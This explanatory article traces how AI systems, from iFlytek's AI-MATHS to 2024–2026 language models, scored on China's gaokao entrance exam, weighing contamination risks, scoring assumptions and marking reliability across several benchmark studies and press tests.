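Searches of the Chinese-language web found no report that the sittings planned for 2019 and 2020 took place, no total score for a full set of papers, and no statement by iFlytek on the outcome. They also found no acceptance review, the formal assessment at the end of a state research project. These searches were far from exhaustive, and a review may exist in company filings or government archives.

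In April 2020, before that year's gaokao, iFlytek published *科大讯飞股份有限公司 2019 年年度报告摘要* (2020), a summary of its annual report that lists its AI breakthroughs. The list for 2017 includes the medical exam and a translation system that had passed the level of a national English test. The list for 2018 includes a professional exam for translators. AI-MATHS does not appear under either year.

The project very probably did not meet its goal by 2020. iFlytek was quick to announce exam results that reflected well on it, and a gaokao total high enough for a leading university would have been the most newsworthy. It is unclear whether a machine ever took the full exam and failed. The company may have tested its systems privately, or dropped the plan without attempting a full set of papers.

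## When did language models reach the target, and how far can their scores be trusted?

In June 2024, Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B scored 546 out of 750 on liberal-arts papers used in Henan province, where that year's first-tier admission line was 521. This appears to be the first total on a full set of papers to exceed a named province's line, and it came four years after the project's deadline. The total included 30 marks for an English listening test that the model never took. By 2026 the best models, including iFlytek's own, were scoring more than 700.

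### One network for every subject

AI-MATHS relied on rules that people wrote for mathematics. A general language model is a single neural network that learns from text and can then attempt any exam paper. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely.

ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) describes how TikTok's parent company trained the model. The model first learned from web pages, books, papers and code, then from images and a larger share of academic material, and finally from very long documents. The developers then had it produce several answers to each problem, used a second model to pick the best, and trained it to give more answers like those. They also trained it to write out long reasoning before answering.

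Such a system needs no new templates or knowledge graph for physics or politics, but contamination is much harder to rule out. The Chengdu team knew which exams it had used to build AI-MATHS, whereas text gathered from the web may include any past paper and its model answers.

### Scores on past papers

Language models did well in English, which the gaokao project had left out. In 2022 a model called Qin scored 138.5 out of 150 on the 2018 National III English paper. Its developers reported that its English results were 40 marks above the student average and 15 above those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model.

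The first broad test came a year later, when *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced GAOKAO-Bench, a collection of 2,811 questions in nine subjects from the national papers of 2010 to 2022. The models saw no worked examples. A program could check the answers to 1,781 of the questions. The other 1,030 needed written answers, each marked by two teachers, and the researchers averaged the two marks.

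To turn the results into a gaokao total, the researchers worked out a mark for each subject:

subject mark = (success rate on machine-checked questions × marks for those questions) + (success rate on teacher-marked questions × marks for those questions)

In liberal-arts mathematics, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 earned 63.3% of the 60 machine-checked marks and 27.9% of the other 90, for a total of 63 out of 150. The same calculation gives 137 for English. GPT-4's overall totals were 485 in liberal arts and 447 in science, the highest of the five models whose written answers the teachers marked. ERNIE-Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu, scored 397 and 333.

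GPT-4's score of 485 was two marks above Shandong's 2017 liberal-arts cutoff. It does not count as meeting the cutoff, because it is an average over questions from 13 years, which no candidate ever took as a single exam.

The questions were also old, so the models could have seen them in training. University of Hong Kong researchers warned in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (2024) that gaokao questions are easy to find online, end up in training text and inflate scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by giving the models the machine-checked questions from the June 2023 exam. The March version of GPT-4, which predates that exam, scored 69.8%, down only slightly from 72.2% on the older questions. ChatGLM-6b, a small Chinese model, fell from 30.8% to 24.1%. GPT-4 therefore seems to owe little of its score on these questions to remembering old papers, though the check did not cover written answers.

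### The crossing in June 2024

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran the first full-paper tests with strong protection against contamination. On 19 June 2024, it published results for Chinese, mathematics and English. The maximum score was 420 because the English listening test was left out. Qwen2-72B scored highest, with 303 (Liu 2024, *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*). All seven models failed mathematics, where the highest score was 75 out of 150.

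*GAOKAO-EVAL* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the totals for all subjects. Apart from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it includes for comparison, it covers only models whose developers had released them for download before 6 June, the day before the exam began, so these models could not have learned from the new questions. The guarantee is weaker for GPT-4o because outsiders can't tell when a company updates a model that it runs on its own servers.

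The laboratory recruited 54 experienced gaokao examiners and did not tell them that machines had written the answers. At least three of them marked each question. The researchers averaged the marks and had large disagreements reviewed.

| Subject (maximum) | Qwen2-72B, text only | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (150) | 124 | 111.5 |
| Mathematics (150) | 68 | 73 |
| English (150) | 139 | 141.5 |
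| History (100) | 85 | 88 |
| Geography (100) | 70 | 59 |
| Politics (100) | 60 | 58 |
| Physics (110) | 42 | 36 |
| Chemistry (100) | 44 | 40 |
| Biology (90) | 48 | 65 |
| **Liberal-arts total (750)** | **546** | **531** |
| **Science total (750)** | **465** | **467** |

Henan, one of the provinces that used these papers, set its 2024 first-tier lines at 521 for liberal arts and 511 for science. Both models passed the liberal arts line but missed the science line by more than 40 marks.

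Whether Qwen2-72B reached the liberal-arts line depends on how the English listening test is scored. Lei and colleagues gave every model the full 30 marks for it. If Qwen2-72B had scored zero on listening, its total would have been 516, five short of the line. It is fairer to scale its 109 out of 120 on the rest of the English paper up to 150, which gives a total of about 543, still above the line. The same correction gives GPT-4o about 529, also above the line.

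Qwen2-72B received no pictures, even in geography. When the researchers sent the questions with images to a smaller Qwen model that could process them, the geography mark fell from 70 to 4 and the liberal-arts total fell to 480. Unlike the systems that Huang and colleagues tested in 2019, Qwen2-72B could earn most of the marks without even a written description of the maps, presumably because it had far more geographical knowledge.

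In 2024, mathematics was among the hardest subjects for the models, the reverse of Liu Qingfeng's ranking. Neither model came near AI-MATHS's score of 105, although that system took an easier liberal-arts paper in a different year. In Chinese, the models were weak in older literature. GPT-4o got 10 of the 22 marks for reading classical prose, and Gao, Dang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *人工智能的语言优势和不足* that GPT-4 was more accurate than real students on modern texts but less accurate on ancient ones.

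The laboratory also entered its own model, WQX, trained on 17.5 million exam questions. WQX came first in science with 468.5, only 1.5 marks ahead of GPT-4o, and scored 531.5 in liberal arts. This training brought a fairly small model level with a leading general one, but its science score was still below Henan's science line.

### Did high marks mean human-like ability?

Lei and colleagues doubted that the models' scores could be trusted. A student who can solve the hard last problem on a mathematics paper can nearly always solve the easy first one, but the models' marks barely depended on how difficult the questions were.

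The researchers measured this with the Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research. It gives the chance that a candidate of ability θ will correctly answer a question of difficulty b:

P = e^(θ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − b))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% for a question two units easier and falls to 12% for one two units harder. The researchers rated difficulty by combining human judgements with comparisons made by language models, then checked how well the curve matched the models' marks. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was about −0.22, meaning that the curve predicted the marks worse than assuming the average mark for every question.

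The models' exam answers contained mistakes that few good students would make. One model invented a classical poem, and another copied out a whole passage when asked for a brief summary. Some answers reached the right result through wrong steps, which made them hard to mark.

This is good evidence that the 2024 models were erratic, but weaker evidence that they differed from people. Individual pupils also lose marks on easy questions, and Lei and colleagues compared the models with a theoretical curve rather than with real pupils' marks on the same questions.

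Their measure of inconsistent marking has a more basic problem. They count the marks that lie more than one standard deviation from the average for a model and subject, and treat a rate above 32% as a sign that examiners disagreed. But about 32% of marks lie that far out in any bell-shaped distribution. The overall figure therefore shows very little, though the 41% rate for one model in politics may be meaningful.

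Lei and colleagues also measured difficulty by how much working OpenAI's o1 wrote for each question. o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. With this measure, R² rose to 0.10, still a poor fit.

### Scores for leading universities in 2025

Models that reason at length soon removed the weakness in mathematics. ByteDance tested five of them on the 2025 papers used in Shandong: its own Seed1.6-Thinking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Seed1.6-Thinking came first in humanities with 683 and second in science with 648. According to ByteDance Seed, both scores were above the past admission thresholds of most universities in Project 985, a government programme for leading universities. Most of the five matched top students in Chinese, mathematics and English.

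ByteDance had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model. It reduced the risk of bias by giving anonymous answers to two experienced gaokao markers and having others review their marks. ByteDance, too, assumed full marks for listening. The ranking of the models is less reliable, partly because DeepSeek-R1 received only the text of the questions while the other models also received the images.

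Poor image quality lowered Seed1.6-Thinking's science score. ByteDance took the papers from the internet, and many diagrams in biology and chemistry were blurred. When it repeated those two subjects with clearer copies, the model's science total rose by 28 marks to 676, though the company puts the gain at 30.

These problems are too small to change the first-tier result. Both original totals are more than 130 marks above Henan's 2024 lines, and the listening test accounts for only 30. It is therefore safe to say that models had passed the first-tier line in science by 2025, though one may have done so earlier in a province with a low line.

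### The Guangdong test in 2026

iFlytek got its full-paper result in June 2026. Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, reported a test by the newspaper's education institute of eight models on that year's papers. Spark X2, iFlytek's language model, tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the physics track, at 708 out of 750. In the history track, only Spark X2 passed 700.

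By then, Guangdong had replaced the old liberal-arts and science streams. Candidates take Chinese, mathematics and English, then either physics or history, and two further subjects. The institute used the most common combinations: physics with chemistry and biology, and history with politics and geography.

| Rank | Physics track | History track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2 (tied) | Spark X2 |
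| 2 | – | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
| 4 | Doubao 2.1 Turbo | Doubao 2.1 Turbo |
| 5 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2 followed in the physics track, in that order.

The institute used the best version of each model on its website, with the reasoning setting at maximum. Every model got the same prompts and one attempt, with no follow-up questions or editing. Two senior teachers marked the written answers independently, without knowing which model had produced them.

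The models' composition marks differed only slightly. Qwen 3.7 Max got the highest, 57 out of 60, and one of the three marks it lost was for writing 1,228 characters. GLM-5.2 got the lowest, 53, because it used stock examples about epidemics and disaster relief and had a predictable theme. On the last mathematics problem, Spark X2 scored 15 out of 17 because it used a symbol from university mathematics.

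The institute used unofficial question papers. It compared several versions circulating online and accepted that its text might differ in places from the real exam. It could not get Guangdong's complete geography paper in time, so it used Shandong's instead. This substitution affects the history-track score but not the physics-track score of 708.

Internet access is a bigger concern. The institute tested the models through their websites after the questions had begun to circulate, and the newspaper does not report whether web search was off. A model that could search might have found published solutions. The newspaper also does not report how the institute handled the listening test, which is worth 30 marks. Without those marks, the joint leaders would still have had 678.

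The article states no connection between the newspaper and iFlytek, but it praises Spark X2 more warmly than any rival. *大模型高考放榜* (Duojing, 2026), an education-trade column, goes further and cites a series of 2026 tests as confirmation of Spark's lead. Spark came first of six models in one of them, a Beijing News mathematics test, with 148 out of 150. The column picked tests that Spark had done well in, so they aren't independent confirmation. It also credits the model's success to iFlytek's long experience in education and its classroom and homework data from more than 60,000 schools. Claude's equal score in the physics track suggests that a general model could do as well without that background.

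According to Yangcheng Evening News, both models' scores of 708 would have placed them among the top candidates whose scores Guangdong withholds. This is a far stricter standard than a first-tier line. A score of 708 is also 197 marks above Henan's 2024 science line, and the differences between the two provinces' papers and scoring are far too small to explain that gap.

### Full marks in mathematics

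In a 2026 test, the technology news site Zhidongxi gave Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, 150 out of 150 on both New Curriculum Standard mathematics papers, I and II (智东西, 2026, *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？*). Yuanbao also scored 142 in Chinese.

One multiple-choice question on paper I shows how Yuanbao worked. It lists twelve numbers: 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. Candidates must split them into six pairs whose sums rise by a constant step d, and say whether d is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The numbers add up to 108, so if the smallest sum is u, 2u + 5d = 36.

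Yuanbao tried each option. A step of 6 would give u = 3, but no pair adds up to less than 4. A step of 8 would make u negative. A step of 2 would give u = 13, which is impossible because two odd numbers have an even sum. A step of 4 gives u = 8, and Yuanbao found pairs with sums of 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. This is a sensible exam technique that does not require a general proof.

Some of Yuanbao's other working had gaps. In a question about a line crossing three circles, it claimed that exactly five lines met a condition when there were more. In another, it divided by an expression without showing that the expression could not be zero. Zhidongxi excused both gaps because they did not affect the final answers, which was fair for multiple-choice and fill-in questions, where only the answer earns marks. On the final problem, which requires a full proof, the site found almost nothing to criticise.

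The perfect score still calls for some caution. Zhidongxi used questions that people had recalled and posted online, and it did not name the rival models, so readers cannot check the comparison. It also showed two compositions by Yuanbao on similar themes, although a candidate can submit only one. Shen Yi, a former head of a gaokao essay-marking group, considered one sound but unoriginal and thought the other might earn full marks.

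How strictly a paper is marked could easily change a score by a mark or two at this level. Zhidongxi published a score of 150, which is full marks, for Yuanbao. A week later, Wu Kang, a mathematics educator, told Yangcheng Evening News that AI would be able to get full marks on an ordinary gaokao mathematics paper in about a year.

### Which questions the models now get wrong

The 2026 results largely address the concern raised by Lei and colleagues. A model that scores 708 loses only 42 marks across six subjects, so it cannot be failing many easy questions. The remaining errors also follow difficulty more closely. Yangcheng Evening News reported that most models had similar accuracy on basic and intermediate mathematics questions and differed mainly on the last problems.

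Zhidongxi found that other Chinese models lost most of their marks on questions 9, 11, 14 and 19 of paper I. Examiners usually put the hardest problems at the end of a section, and questions 11, 14 and 19 end the multiple-answer, fill-in and full-solution sections. A strong pupil would probably lose marks there too. Neither outlet compared the models' marks with pupils' results question by question, so the evidence that models and pupils struggle with the same questions is only suggestive.

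Wang Yuxin, a final-year pupil in Tianjin, still reported errors of the older kind in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Wang said that an AI tool sometimes gave wrong steps for unusual physics questions or altered gaokao questions, and that its answers on Chinese reading could be formulaic and fail to match the marking scheme. Xinhua does not name the tool, which may have been much weaker than the models in the Guangdong test. But altered questions are a useful check, because a model that had only memorised the originals would get them wrong.
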